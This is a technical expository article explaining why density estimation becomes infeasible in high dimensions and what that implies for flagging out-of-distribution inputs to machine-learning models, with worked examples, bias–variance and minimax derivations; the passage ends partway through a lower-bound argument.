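# Why density estimation fails in high dimensions, and what this means for detecting unfamiliar inputs

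## Density estimation and the idea of flagging improbable inputs

Density estimation means inferring an unknown probability distribution from a finite set of observations. Statisticians have long used it to explore data, since an estimated density shows how many peaks a distribution has, how lopsided it is and how far its tails reach. In machine learning, a model trained on one kind of data often fails on another, so its operators would like a warning when an unfamiliar input arrives. An estimated density seems like a natural way to provide one, because there is reason to doubt the model's answer for an input if the training data almost never fall near it.

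Flagging improbable inputs is a sound approach for data with one or two coordinates, but it has two problems for data with thousands, such as photographs. Without strong assumptions, the number of observations needed for a good density estimate grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Even a perfect density can be a poor guide to which inputs are unfamiliar.

### What a density is

*Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (Silverman, 1986) lists the lengths of 107 eruptions of Old Faithful, a geyser in Yellowstone National Park. The shortest lasted 1.67 minutes and the longest 4.93. Twenty-nine lasted at least 4 minutes but less than 4.5, so a reasonable estimate of the probability that an eruption's length falls in that interval is 29/107, or about 0.27. Dividing by the interval's width, 0.5 minutes, gives an estimated probability density of 0.54 per minute around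 4.25 minutes. Only 4 eruptions lasted between 2.5 and 3 minutes, so the estimated density there is about 0.07 per minute.

In general, the density of a random quantity $X$ is the function $f$ whose area over an interval equals the probability of landing in it:

$$P(a < X < b) = \int_a^b f(x)\,dx$$

The total area under the curve must be 1, because $X$ has to land somewhere, but the curve's height can exceed 1. A density is an amount of probability per unit of length, so its value depends on the units. If we record the same eruptions in hours, the half-minute interval becomes 1/120 of an hour wide. The probability is still 0.27, but the density is now about 32.5 per hour. The probability that an eruption lasts exactly 4.2 minutes, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero, although the density at 4.2 is high.

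The 107 eruptions are a sample of size $n = 107$, a set of observations that we assume were drawn independently from the same distribution. One number describes each eruption, so the dimension is $d = 1$. If we also recorded the waiting time before each eruption, the dimension would be 2 and the density would be probability per unit of area. Even a tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, so $d = 3{,}072$. The definition of density is the same, except that a region of 3,072-dimensional space replaces the interval.

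There are two broad ways to estimate $f$. The parametric way is to assume a formula with a few unknown numbers and estimate them. The usual example is the normal distribution, or bell curve, whose unknown numbers are its mean and variance. For the eruptions, the mean is 3.46 minutes and the standard deviation is 1.04 minutes. The resulting bell curve implies that about 16 eruptions lasted between 2.5 and 3 minutes, but only 4 did. Old Faithful has short eruptions and long ones with few in between, and a single bell curve cannot dip in the middle, so collecting more data would not fix the mismatch.

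Silverman's book is about non-parametric methods, which assume little beyond the existence of a density (and usually some smoothness) and let the observations determine its shape. Counting eruptions in half-minute intervals is a crude example. Hodge and Austin (2004) note in *A survey of outlier detection methodologies* that parametric methods are fast and highly accurate when the data follow the assumed formula, but that many data sets follow no such formula. Non-parametric methods are more flexible but need more data, and the amount they need rises steeply with $d$.

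### Why a model needs a check on its inputs

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on examples kept out of training. The result is an average over the distribution that produced those examples, and by itself it is no evidence of accuracy on any other distribution. *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), describes a classifier that has to tell electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector. Real particles arrive without labels, so physicists train and test the classifier on simulated ones, and no simulation is perfect. An imperfect training set may only produce a worse classifier. According to the review, the serious error comes from the mismatch between the data on which physicists measured the classifier's performance and the data to which they apply it. Similarly, a classifier that learned to recognise chairs and bikes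 from photographs may do badly on paintings of them (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*).

A drop in accuracy would matter less if the model's own confidence dropped with it. There is a simple reason why it need not. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, works through a problem with two classes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, whose inputs follow bell curves of equal width along a line. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the first class as

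$$P(C_1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid C_1)\,P(C_1)}{p(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

where $a$ is a linear function of $x$. Take two equally common classes centred at $+1$ and $-1$, each with standard deviation 1. Then $a = 2x$. At $x = 10$ the formula makes the first class more than 99.999999 per cent probable, while the density of inputs there is about $5 \times 10^{-19}$. The calculation is correct: if the input came from one of these two classes, it was almost certainly the first. But the division by $p(x)$ has removed the information that inputs near 10 practically never occur. A classifier can be at its most confident exactly where it has no experience.

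*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) included this failure among its five research problems about accidents, under the heading of robustness to distributional change. Amodei and colleagues reported seeing speech recognisers trained on clean recordings transcribe noisy ones badly and with high confidence. They imagined a cleaning robot that meets its first office pet and tries to wash it with soap. Safety checks can fail in the same way. If a robot relies on a learned vision system to confirm that its route is clear, an unfamiliar scene can make the check fail with no outward sign. They wanted a model that often performs well on the new distribution and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Most systems, they wrote, come with only a brittle, implicit guarantee of good performance when the training and test distributions are identical,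 a condition that is hard to verify and rarely true.

### Bishop's threshold rule

The proposal to use a density for this purpose is two decades older. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) noted that companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel inputs, ones that differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of error and proposed a quantitative way to assess novelty. He applied it to monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry a mixture of fluids.

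The rule takes a few lines. Fit a density estimate $\hat p$ to the training inputs, ignoring their labels. Choose a threshold $\tau$. When a new input $x$ arrives, compute $\log \hat p(x)$, and flag $x$ if

$$\log \hat p(x) < \log \tau$$

The rule flags an input if the logarithm of its estimated density is below a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise accepts the network's output. Densities in many dimensions are often too large or too small to handle directly, and taking the logarithm avoids this without changing their order. An input is never flagged for having a high density. The threshold is commonly set so that a small share of held-out inputs from the training distribution, such as 5 per cent, falls below it. For Old Faithful, a density threshold of 0.1 per minute would flag an eruption of 9 minutes, and also one of 2.7 minutes, which lies in the gap between short and long eruptions.

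Like Bishop, Smyth (1993) had suggested using a density model of the inputs. *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* paired this model with a classifier of known faults, so that a monitoring system could cope with faults absent from its training data. Flagging improbable inputs appeals to engineers because it requires no examples of the inputs it is meant to detect. As Hodge and Austin remark, it would be extremely costly to deliberately damage an aircraft engine just to record how it behaves when faulty, and past records by definition don't contain new methods of fraud.

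*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test in which Bishop fitted the model to data from four classes, and the threshold separated them from data from a fifth. Each input was a vector of only 16 numbers. Morningstar and colleagues suspect that the success was a coincidence or was partly due to the low dimension, because later groups found that neural networks fitted to images often assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

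### Three questions about an input

"Is this input unfamiliar?" can mean at least three things, and the literature slides between them.

The first question is whether the density at $x$ is low. Bishop's rule checks this, and the answer depends on the choice of threshold.

The second question is whether $x$ lies outside the support of the distribution, which is the smallest closed region that contains all of its probability. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, use essentially this criterion, defining an outlier as a point where the training density is zero. The two criteria coincide only if the threshold in the first question is zero. The support criterion can also fail to flag anything. A bell curve, for example, is positive everywhere, so even an eruption of a thousand minutes lies within its support.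 For natural images, the criterion may instead flag too much. They may occupy a thin surface within the space of all pixel values, and a little noise is likely to push an ordinary photograph off it. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, therefore ask whether points off that surface are clearly foreign.

The third question is whether $x$ came from a different distribution. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from any other. A point's location settles this only in special cases. If a second geyser's eruptions all lasted between 4 and 4.5 minutes, every one would be OOD for a model of Old Faithful, yet would fall where Old Faithful's density is high, well inside its support. Conversely, the 2.72-minute eruption in Silverman's table has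 low density but is in-distribution, because it came from Old Faithful. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, noting that outliers may simply come from low-density regions of the training distribution, without any shift.

Some researchers define the term more narrowly, which makes the questions more similar. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work, so they wrote their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers. It counts a second distribution as OOD only if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. This would exclude the second geyser's eruption lengths. In practice, the benchmark classifies images as OOD based on their category. A photograph of an apple is OOD for a classifier whose classes are all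 animals and vehicles. Blurring a photograph of a dog changes the distribution of pixels, but the image is still in-distribution if "dog" is one of the classes. A reader comparing two papers on OOD detection has to check which convention each one follows.

The question an operator cares about most, whether the model's answer will be wrong, is not one of the three. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues (2022) altered the brightness of test images and found a level at which accuracy had fallen by about 13 per cent but the classifier still got more than 80 per cent of the images right. Flagging all those images would throw away mostly correct answers. Models also give wrong answers on familiar inputs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the distribution of inputs can stay the same while the relationship between inputs and correct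 answers changes, and no detector that examines only inputs could detect this.

### How researchers score a detector

Nearly every detector, whether or not it uses a density, computes a strangeness score for each input and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold. For Bishop's rule, the score is $-\log \hat p(x)$. At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags.

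Suppose five in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and four OOD inputs score 3.5, 6, 7 and 9. If the detector flags every input that scores above a threshold of 5, it catches three of the four OOD inputs and raises a false alarm on one of the five in-distribution inputs, which gives a detection rate of 75 per cent and a false alarm rate of 20 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 3.2 catches all four OOD inputs but doubles the false alarm rate to 40 per cent. Raising it to 8.5 eliminates the false alarms but catches only one OOD input.

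Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as stranger than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The OOD input at 3.5 scores higher than three of the familiar inputs, those at 6 and 7 score higher than four each, and the one at 9 scores higher than all five, so the AUROC is 16/20 = 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds and an operator has to pick one, Zhang and colleagues also report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 per cent of OOD inputs.

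A detector with good test results can still be useless if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose they make up 100 of every 100,000 inputs, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary inputs. It will flag 95 OOD inputs and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. Every AUROC also depends on which OOD inputs the researchers chose for the test. For example, Yoon and colleagues note that a detector for a traffic-sign classifier may do well on photographs of cats without doing well on photographs of dogs.

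## How histograms and kernel estimators run out of data

Counting Old Faithful's eruptions in half-minute intervals produces a histogram, the simplest density estimator. In $d$ dimensions the intervals become cubes, or cells, with sides of length $h$ and volume $h^d$. The estimate at a point $x$ is the share of the sample in the same cell, divided by the cell's volume:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{\text{number of observations in the cell containing } x}{n\,h^d}$$

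Ten bins per axis make ten cells on a line, 100 on a plane and $10^d$ in $d$ dimensions. A million observations with ten coordinates each can occupy at most a million of the $10^{10}$ cells, so at least 99.99 per cent of the cells are empty, and the histogram gives each of those a density of zero. Bishop's rule would flag every new input that landed in an empty cell. If the data were uniform, it would flag all but at most one in 10,000 ordinary inputs. Real data cluster, so fewer would be flagged. Coarser bins don't help much, because even two bins per axis make about $10^{925}$ cells for the 3,072 numbers of a tiny colour image.

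The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for the problems this growth in volume causes. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) illustrates it with evenly spaced points. A hundred points cover an interval of length 1 with gaps of 0.01, but covering a five-dimensional unit cube at the same spacing takes $10^{10}$ points.

### The kernel estimator

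A histogram wastes some of its data for a reason unrelated to dimension. Its cells have fixed edges, so an observation just across an edge from $x$ counts for nothing, while one at the far end of the cell counts in full. The kernel density estimator removes the edges by centring a neighbourhood on $x$ itself:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the observations. The kernel $K$ is a fixed symmetric bump with total volume 1, often a bell curve, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. The formula centers a copy of the kernel, scaled to have mass $1/n$, on each observation and adds up the copies. With a flat kernel that extends a quarter of a minute to each side, the estimate for Old Faithful at 4.25 minutes comes from the 29 eruptions between 4 and 4.5 minutes and is again 0.54 per minute. A bell-shaped kernel gives nearby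 observations more weight than distant ones.

*Density Estimation*, a set of statistics lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, says that the shape of the kernel matters little but the bandwidth $h$ matters a great deal. A small $h$ leaves a spike at each observation, while a large $h$ smooths the estimate so much that the two peaks in the Old Faithful eruption data merge into one.

### Bias, variance and the best bandwidth

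Two errors pull the bandwidth in opposite directions, and the cost of high dimension comes from the compromise between them.

Bias is the gap between the average estimate, over all the samples that might have turned up, and the true density $p(x)$. Averaging the formula over random observations gives

$$E[\hat p(x)] = \int K(v)\, p(x + hv)\, dv$$

which is the true density blurred over a neighbourhood of size $h$. Suppose $p$ has two bounded derivatives in every direction and expand it around $x$. The constant term returns $p(x)$. The slope contributes nothing, because the kernel is symmetric and the excess on the uphill side cancels the deficit on the downhill side. Curvature is the first thing that survives:

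$$E[\hat p(x)] - p(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\, h^2\, \Delta p(x)$$

where $\kappa$ is the kernel's variance along one axis and $\Delta p$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $p$. Blurring lowers peaks and fills valleys. The bias is of order $h^2$, so its square is of order $h^4$.

Variance measures how much the estimate jumps from one sample to the next. Each term in the sum is zero or negligible unless its observation falls within about $h$ of $x$, which happens with probability of order $p(x)h^d$. When it does, the term is of order $1/h^d$. The average square of a term is therefore of order $p(x)h^d \times 1/h^{2d} = p(x)/h^d$, and averaging $n$ independent terms divides this by $n$:

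$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat p(x)] \approx \frac{c\,p(x)}{n h^d}$$

where $c$ is the integral of $K^2$. The quantity $n h^d p(x)$ is roughly the number of observations in the neighbourhood. The standard deviation of the estimate, as a fraction of the true density, is about one over the square root of that count. This is awkward for anyone who wants to flag improbable inputs, because the count is smallest where the density is low, and that is where the threshold sits.

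The mean squared error, averaged over the whole space, is the sum of squared bias and variance. With $A$ and $B$ for the constants,

$$\text{error}(h) \approx A h^4 + \frac{B}{n h^d}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives $4Ah^3 = dB/(n h^{d+1})$, and so

$$h^* = \left(\frac{dB}{4An}\right)^{1/(d+4)} \propto n^{-1/(d+4)}, \qquad \text{error}(h^*) \propto n^{-4/(d+4)}$$

In one dimension, a kernel estimator's error falls as $n^{-4/5}$, nearly as fast as the $n^{-1}$ of a parametric method with the right formula. A histogram's error falls more slowly because its cells are not centred on the point $x$ where the density is estimated, so the effect of the density's slope does not cancel. For densities with bounded slope, the Carnegie Mellon University notes derive a histogram error of order $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions.

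In 100 dimensions the kernel estimator's exponent is $-4/104$. Halving the error takes $2^{(d+4)/4}$ times as many observations, which is 2.4 times as many when $d = 1$, 11 times when $d = 10$ and 67 million times when $d = 100$. When the sample grows from 100 observations to a million, the bandwidth $h$ can shrink by a factor of 6.3 in one dimension, but by less than 9 per cent in 100 dimensions. A narrower bandwidth would leave too few observations in each neighbourhood.

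The constants $A$ and $B$ depend on the unknown density, so nobody can compute $h^*$ directly. A common substitute is leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates the density at each observation from all the others and picks the bandwidth with the lowest estimated error. The Carnegie Mellon University notes cite a theorem by Stone (1984) that, if the density is bounded, this choice does as well as the best possible bandwidth once the sample is large enough. Even with a well-chosen bandwidth, the method still needs a large amount of data in high dimensions.

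### How many observations the method needs

One way to turn the exponent into sample sizes is to fix an accuracy and ask what it costs as $d$ grows. *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online lecture notes, takes the accuracy that 100 observations achieve in one dimension. If the constants are the same in every dimension, matching it requires

$$n_d = 100^{(d+4)/5}$$

Each extra coordinate then multiplies the required sample size by about 2.5. The estimator needs 251 observations in two dimensions, 63,096 in eight, about $10^{41.6}$ in 100, and about $10^{1230}$ for the small colour image.

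The constants are not the same in every dimension, however. Silverman's book avoids the shortcut by fixing one density, the standard normal in $d$ dimensions, for which the error has an exact formula. He used a normal kernel and asked how large a sample must be before the mean squared error at the peak, divided by the squared height of the peak, drops below 0.1. With the bell curves put into the definitions of bias and variance, that ratio is

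$$\left(1 - (1+h^2)^{-d/2}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\left[h^{-d}(h^2+2)^{-d/2} - (1+h^2)^{-d}\right]$$

and Silverman took the bandwidth that makes it smallest.

| Dimension | Matching 100 observations at $d = 1$, constants ignored | Silverman's requirement at the peak of a normal density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 |
| 2 | 251 | 19 |
| 3 | 631 | 67 |
| 4 | 1,585 | 223 |
| 5 | 3,981 | 768 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 2,790 |
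| 7 | 25,119 | 10,700 |
| 8 | 63,096 | 43,700 |
| 9 | 158,489 | 187,000 |
| 10 | 398,107 | 842,000 |

His standard is lenient. A ratio of 0.1 allows a typical error of about 32 per cent of the true height, at one point, for a density about as smooth as anyone could hope for, with a bandwidth chosen by someone who already knows the true density. That is why four observations are enough in one dimension. By ten dimensions the requirement is 842,000, which exceeds the figure in the other column because each new coordinate multiplies the requirement by more than three, compared with about 2.5 in that column. At $d = 100$ the exact formula gives roughly $10^{94}$ observations, while the rule that ignores constants gives $10^{41.6}$, so the simpler rule's estimate can be far too low. Part of the gap arises because the error is measured at the peak, and very few observations from a high-dimensional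 normal distribution land near its centre.

### Why neighbourhoods empty out

The formulas have a geometric cause. If the data are uniform in a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that contains a fraction $r$ of them must have sides of length $r^{1/d}$. To contain 1 per cent of the data, the sides must be 0.01 long in one dimension, 0.63 in ten and 0.955 in 100. Averaging over a neighbourhood that spans 95.5 per cent of every axis blurs away nearly everything about the density's shape. A smaller neighbourhood, with sides of 0.1, contains only a fraction $10^{-d}$ of the data.

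Distances to the nearest observation behave in the same way. Scatter $n$ points uniformly in a ball of radius 1. The chance that one of them lies farther than $r$ from the centre is $1 - r^d$, and the chance that all of them do is $(1 - r^d)^n$. Setting this to one half gives the median distance from the centre to the nearest point:

$$r = \left(1 - 2^{-1/n}\right)^{1/d}$$

For $n = 100$ the distance is 0.007 when $d = 1$, 0.083 when $d = 2$, 0.608 when $d = 10$ and 0.905 when $d = 50$. These figures appear in a set of data-mining slides also titled *The curse of dimensionality*, although the slides describe the points as filling a cube and the formula is for a ball. With 50 coordinates, the nearest observation is typically nine-tenths of the way from the centre of the data to the edge. In ten dimensions, collecting ten times as many observations reduces the distance only from 0.608 to 0.483.

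For points that fill a $d$-dimensional cube, the lecture notes *The curse of dimensionality* prove a lower bound on the average distance from a new random point to the nearest of $n$ others. The chance that some observation lies within a distance $t$ of the new point is at most $n$ times the volume of a ball of radius $t$, and that volume is proportional to $t^d$. The product stays small until $t$ reaches the order of $n^{-1/d}$, so the average distance is at least of that order. Halving this bound takes $2^d$ times as many observations, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

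### When distances become nearly equal

Sparsity has a companion effect. In many high-dimensional data sets the nearest observation is hardly nearer than the farthest.

If the $d$ coordinates of each observation are independent standard normal numbers, the distance from a typical observation to the others averages about $\sqrt{2d}$, because each coordinate adds about 2 on average to the squared distance. Random variations in the separate coordinates largely cancel, so the standard deviation of the distance settles at about 0.87, however large $d$ becomes. In 100 dimensions, where the average distance is about 14.1, the standard deviation is 6 per cent of the average. It falls to 1.1 per cent in 3,072 dimensions, where the average distance is about 78.4.

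*When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (Beyer et al., 1999) shows that if the variance of the distance, divided by the square of its mean, goes to zero as dimensions are added, then for a fixed number of observations the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest goes to 1. Independent coordinates of similar size satisfy this condition.

Many datasets don't satisfy this condition. Suppose the observations form two clouds of the kind just described, with centres that differ by 2 in every coordinate. The squared distance is then about $2d$ between members of the same cloud and about $6d$ between members of different clouds. Distances between clouds are therefore about 1.73 times those within a cloud, whether $d$ is ten or a million, and extra coordinates make the separation more reliable. If the clouds differ in just one coordinate out of 3,072, the squared distances are about 6,144 and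 6,148, and the difference is too small to detect against the random variation. The contrast between near and far thus depends more on how many coordinates carry information about it than on the total number of coordinates. It also remains when all the coordinates vary together, as they would if one hidden quantity determined them.

Distance is therefore still meaningful in high dimensions. Nearly equal distances tend to produce unequal terms in a kernel estimate.

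### A few observations decide the estimate

A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $h$ gives an observation at distance $D$ a weight proportional to $e^{-D^2/2h^2}$. The ratio of two observations' weights therefore depends on the absolute difference between their squared distances, which grows with the dimension $d$ even as the relative difference shrinks. For standard normal data in 51 dimensions, the squared distance from a typical point averages about 102, with a standard deviation of about 17.5. An observation whose squared distance is one standard deviation below average has 2.6 times the weight of an average one when the bandwidth is 3, and about 49,000 times the weight when it is 0.9.

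*Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (Biroli and Mézard, 2024) works out when this imbalance becomes dominant. The derivation above justified its approximations by keeping $d$ fixed and letting $n$ grow, as textbook analysis does. Biroli and Mézard instead let both grow with $\alpha = (\log n)/d$ held constant, so that the sample size is exponential in the dimension. Using methods from the physics of disordered materials, they found three regimes separated by two bandwidths, $h_{CLT}$ and $h_G$.

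When the bandwidth is above $h_{CLT}$, many observations contribute to the estimate, and it varies around its average in a bell curve, as standard theory predicts. Between $h_G$ and $h_{CLT}$, the estimate still settles on its average, but its fluctuations have heavy tails, so very large deviations are much more common than a bell curve would allow. Below $h_G$, a handful of observations supply most of the sum. The average is then far above the estimate from a typical sample, because in rare samples an observation lies unusually close to $x$ and makes the estimate enormous.

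One worked example has 164 observations in 51 dimensions, so $\alpha$ is 0.1. For normal data and a normal kernel, the theoretical values are about 1.61 for $h_{CLT}$ and about 1.37 for $h_G$. In 100,000 simulated samples, the logarithm of the estimate clustered around the logarithm of its average when the bandwidth was 3, but around a different value when the bandwidth was 0.9.

Even a sensible choice of bandwidth can fall in the lower regime. The value 0.9 is close to the one that minimises the mean squared error in this example. Biroli and Mézard also considered the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a criterion better suited to high dimensions, which is the average gap between the logarithms of the true and estimated densities. For normal data, the bandwidth that minimises this divergence always lies below $h_G$. Their predicted divergence agreed very well with simulations of 10,000 observations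 in 1,000 dimensions, for three kernel shapes.

Below $h_{CLT}$, the bias–variance calculation still gives the correct mean squared error, but untypical samples dominate the variance, so that figure is a poor guide to the error on the one sample an engineer has. When the closest observation dominates the kernel sum, $-\log \hat p(x)$ is, to leading order, a constant plus the squared distance to that observation divided by $2h^2$. Applying Bishop's rule to such an estimate is therefore close to flagging an input when its nearest training example is too far away.

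More data lower both thresholds, but very slowly. By Biroli and Mézard's formula for standard normal data in 51 dimensions, lowering $h_G$ to 1, the standard deviation of a single coordinate, takes about 81,000 observations, and lowering it to 0.5 takes about $10^{16}$. In 3,072 dimensions, even a threshold of 1 requires about $10^{296}$ observations. They mention 10,000 images in 500 dimensions as a realistic case. If those images were standard normal, $h_G$ would be about 2.35, and a kernel wide enough to exceed it would blur each image across more than the whole spread of the data. The threshold for real images would be different because their pixels are strongly correlated.

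### Settling for less than the exact density

Given the rate $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, the Carnegie Mellon University notes call it "hopeless" to estimate a high-dimensional density precisely in mean squared error or any similar measure. They propose the weaker aim of finding the regions that contain most of the probability. That may seem enough to flag unfamiliar inputs, since Bishop's rule only has to place each input on the correct side of a threshold.

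One way to pursue the weaker aim is to hold $h$ fixed and estimate the blurred density $p_h$, the average that appeared in the bias calculation. The bias no longer counts as an error, because the blur is now part of the target. As $n$ grows, the largest gap between $\hat p$ and $p_h$ shrinks at a rate of about $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$, whatever the dimension. The catch is in the constant. The theorem behind this rate bounds the chance of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ by

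$$c_1\, e^{-c_2\, n h^d \varepsilon^2}$$

and $n$ enters only through the product $n h^d$. In 100 dimensions with $h = 0.5$, $h^d$ is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, so the guarantee is weak until the sample approaches $10^{30}$. A wide blur makes the constant harmless but may erase the features that distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The notes concede that it is unclear how to choose $h$.

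Statisticians had read the curse of dimensionality as confining kernel methods to a few dimensions. In *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, Scott and Wand (1991) argued that this view was too pessimistic, partly because of how statisticians measured error. The predicted required sample sizes were substantially smaller under absolute error than under squared error, and smaller still under a criterion based on the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of an estimate divided by its mean). Scott and Wand also presented a kernel density estimate in ten dimensions.

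Absolute error is easier to interpret than squared error. If $\hat p$ is itself a density, the integral of $|\hat p - p|$ is twice the largest error the estimate makes in the probability of any region. Devroye (1988), in *Asymptotic Performance Bounds for the Kernel Estimate*, points out that rescaling the axes changes squared error, which therefore has no absolute meaning, but leaves absolute error the same. He also cites a lower bound for large samples in one dimension. Even for the easiest density, an ordinary kernel estimate with a non-negative kernel has an expected absolute error of at least about $0.86\,n^{-2/5}$. At $n = 100$ this is 0.14, so the estimate gets the probability of some region wrong by an average of at least about 7 percentage points. The benchmark in the sample-size table, which requires $10^{41.6}$ observations in 100 dimensions, is therefore a modest level of accuracy.

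Changing the measure does not remove the exponential growth, though. Absolute error combines a bias of order $h^2$ with a random part of order $1/\sqrt{n h^d}$. Balancing the two gives the same bandwidth order, $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, which fits Scott and Wand's finding that the best bandwidths at a point are nearly equal under the two measures. The resulting error is of order $n^{-2/(d+4)}$, so the sample needed for a fixed accuracy still grows exponentially with $d$. The coefficient of variation is less demanding because it measures how steady an estimate is and leaves out its bias, so a heavily blurred estimate can score well and still be wrong. Scott and Wand's objection is strongest for moderate dimensions such as their ten, where a large constant factor can decide whether a data set is big enough, but it makes little difference at 3,072 dimensions.

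They also suggested that the curse of dimensionality is as much a lack of full rank in the data as sparseness. Data lack full rank when some coordinates are combinations of others, so the observations lie in a flat slice of the space that has fewer dimensions than there are coordinates. If a machine's ten readings are all weighted sums of three underlying quantities, every observation lies in a three-dimensional slice of ten-dimensional space. That slice has no ten-dimensional volume, so the observations have no density in ten dimensions.

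Curved data cause the same failure. The Carnegie Mellon University notes give the example of points that lie exactly on a circle in the plane. As a small disc around one of these points shrinks, the probability inside it falls in proportion to its radius, but its area falls with the square of the radius, so the ratio of probability to area grows without limit. Cross-validation then selects a bandwidth of zero. More data would not help, because the points have no two-dimensional density for the kernel estimator to estimate. The data are still simple, since a single angle describes each point.

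## Why no estimator avoids the exponential cost without assumptions

The sample sizes given so far are for histograms and kernel estimators. Exponential growth is provably unavoidable for any method, including neural networks, if all we know about the density is that it is smooth. Unless the sample size grows exponentially with the dimension, every estimator does badly on some smooth density.

### A contest over the worst density

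It is no use judging an estimator on a single density. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns the same curve is perfect if that curve happens to be the truth. Statisticians therefore often judge estimators by their worst case, which we can picture as a contest. A statistician and an opponent agree on a class $\mathcal{F}$ of possible densities. The statistician announces an estimator, and the opponent, having seen it, picks the density in $\mathcal{F}$ on which it does worst. The score is the average error over samples of size $n$ from that density. The minimax risk is the lowest score that a statistician can guarantee:

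$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \inf_{\hat p}\;\sup_{p\in\mathcal{F}}\; E\int \big(\hat p(x)-p(x)\big)^2\,dx$$

The infimum runs over every rule that turns $n$ observations into an estimate, and the supremum runs over the class. *Minimax Theory*, a set of lecture notes, points out that an upper bound on $R_n$ is easy to get, because the worst-case error of any estimator is one. A lower bound is harder because it must hold for every estimator.

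If the class contains every density, no estimator can guarantee a small error. McDonald (2017), in *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension*, notes that this is true even in one dimension. For example, suppose the opponent divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a billion equal strips, picks half of them at random, and sets the density to 2 on those and 0 on the rest. In a sample of 1,000 observations, the chance that any two share a strip is about 0.1 per cent. If none do, the sample looks just like a sample from a uniform distribution, and the statistician can't tell which of the strips without observations have density 0. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the opponent can use finer strips.

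The usual remedy is to assume the density is smooth. A density has smoothness $s$ near a point if its value at distance $r$ from the point differs from a Taylor polynomial by at most a constant times $r^s$. A bounded slope gives $s = 1$, and bounded second derivatives, which we assumed in the kernel calculation, give $s = 2$.

### Stone's rate

Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, settled how well anyone can estimate the value of such a density at a point. The best achievable squared error is of order

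$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

Stone proved that no estimator can beat this rate across the whole class and that a suitable kernel estimator achieves it. Several others, starting with Farrell and Chentsov in 1972, had already published lower bounds for density estimation. The exponent is the same for squared error integrated over a bounded region.

For $s = 2$ the rate is $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, exactly what the kernel estimator achieved. The exponential cost was therefore not a weakness of kernels.

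### Hiding bumps in a flat density

The lower bound comes from building a family of smooth densities that nobody can tell apart. The opponent starts with a flat density of 1 on the unit cube and cuts the cube into cells with sides of length $h$, which makes $h^{-d}$ cells. To each cell the opponent adds a small smooth bump that raises the density in one half of the cell and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, so that the total probability is still 1. Each bump has a free sign, and flipping the sign swaps the two halves. In symbols,

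$$p_\tau(x) = 1 + c\,h^s \sum_j \tau_j\, g\!\left(\frac{x-x_j}{h}\right), \qquad \tau_j = \pm 1$$

where $g$ is the shape of the bump, $x_j$ is the centre of cell $j$ and $c$ is a small constant. In ten dimensions with $h = 1/2$ there are 1,024 cells, and so $2^{1024}$ possible densities.

The height $h^s$ is the largest that the smoothness assumption allows. Squeezing a fixed shape into a cell of width $h$ multiplies its $s$-th derivative by $h^{-s}$, so the height has to be multiplied by $h^s$ to keep that derivative bounded.

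Now consider what it takes to find the sign in one cell. About $nh^d$ observations fall there. Without a bump they would split evenly between the two halves, apart from a random imbalance of about $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$ as a fraction of the total. The bump shifts the split by a fraction of about $h^s$. The shift stands out from the noise only if $h^s$ is at least about $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$, which is the same as

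$$n\,h^{2s+d} \gtrsim 1$$

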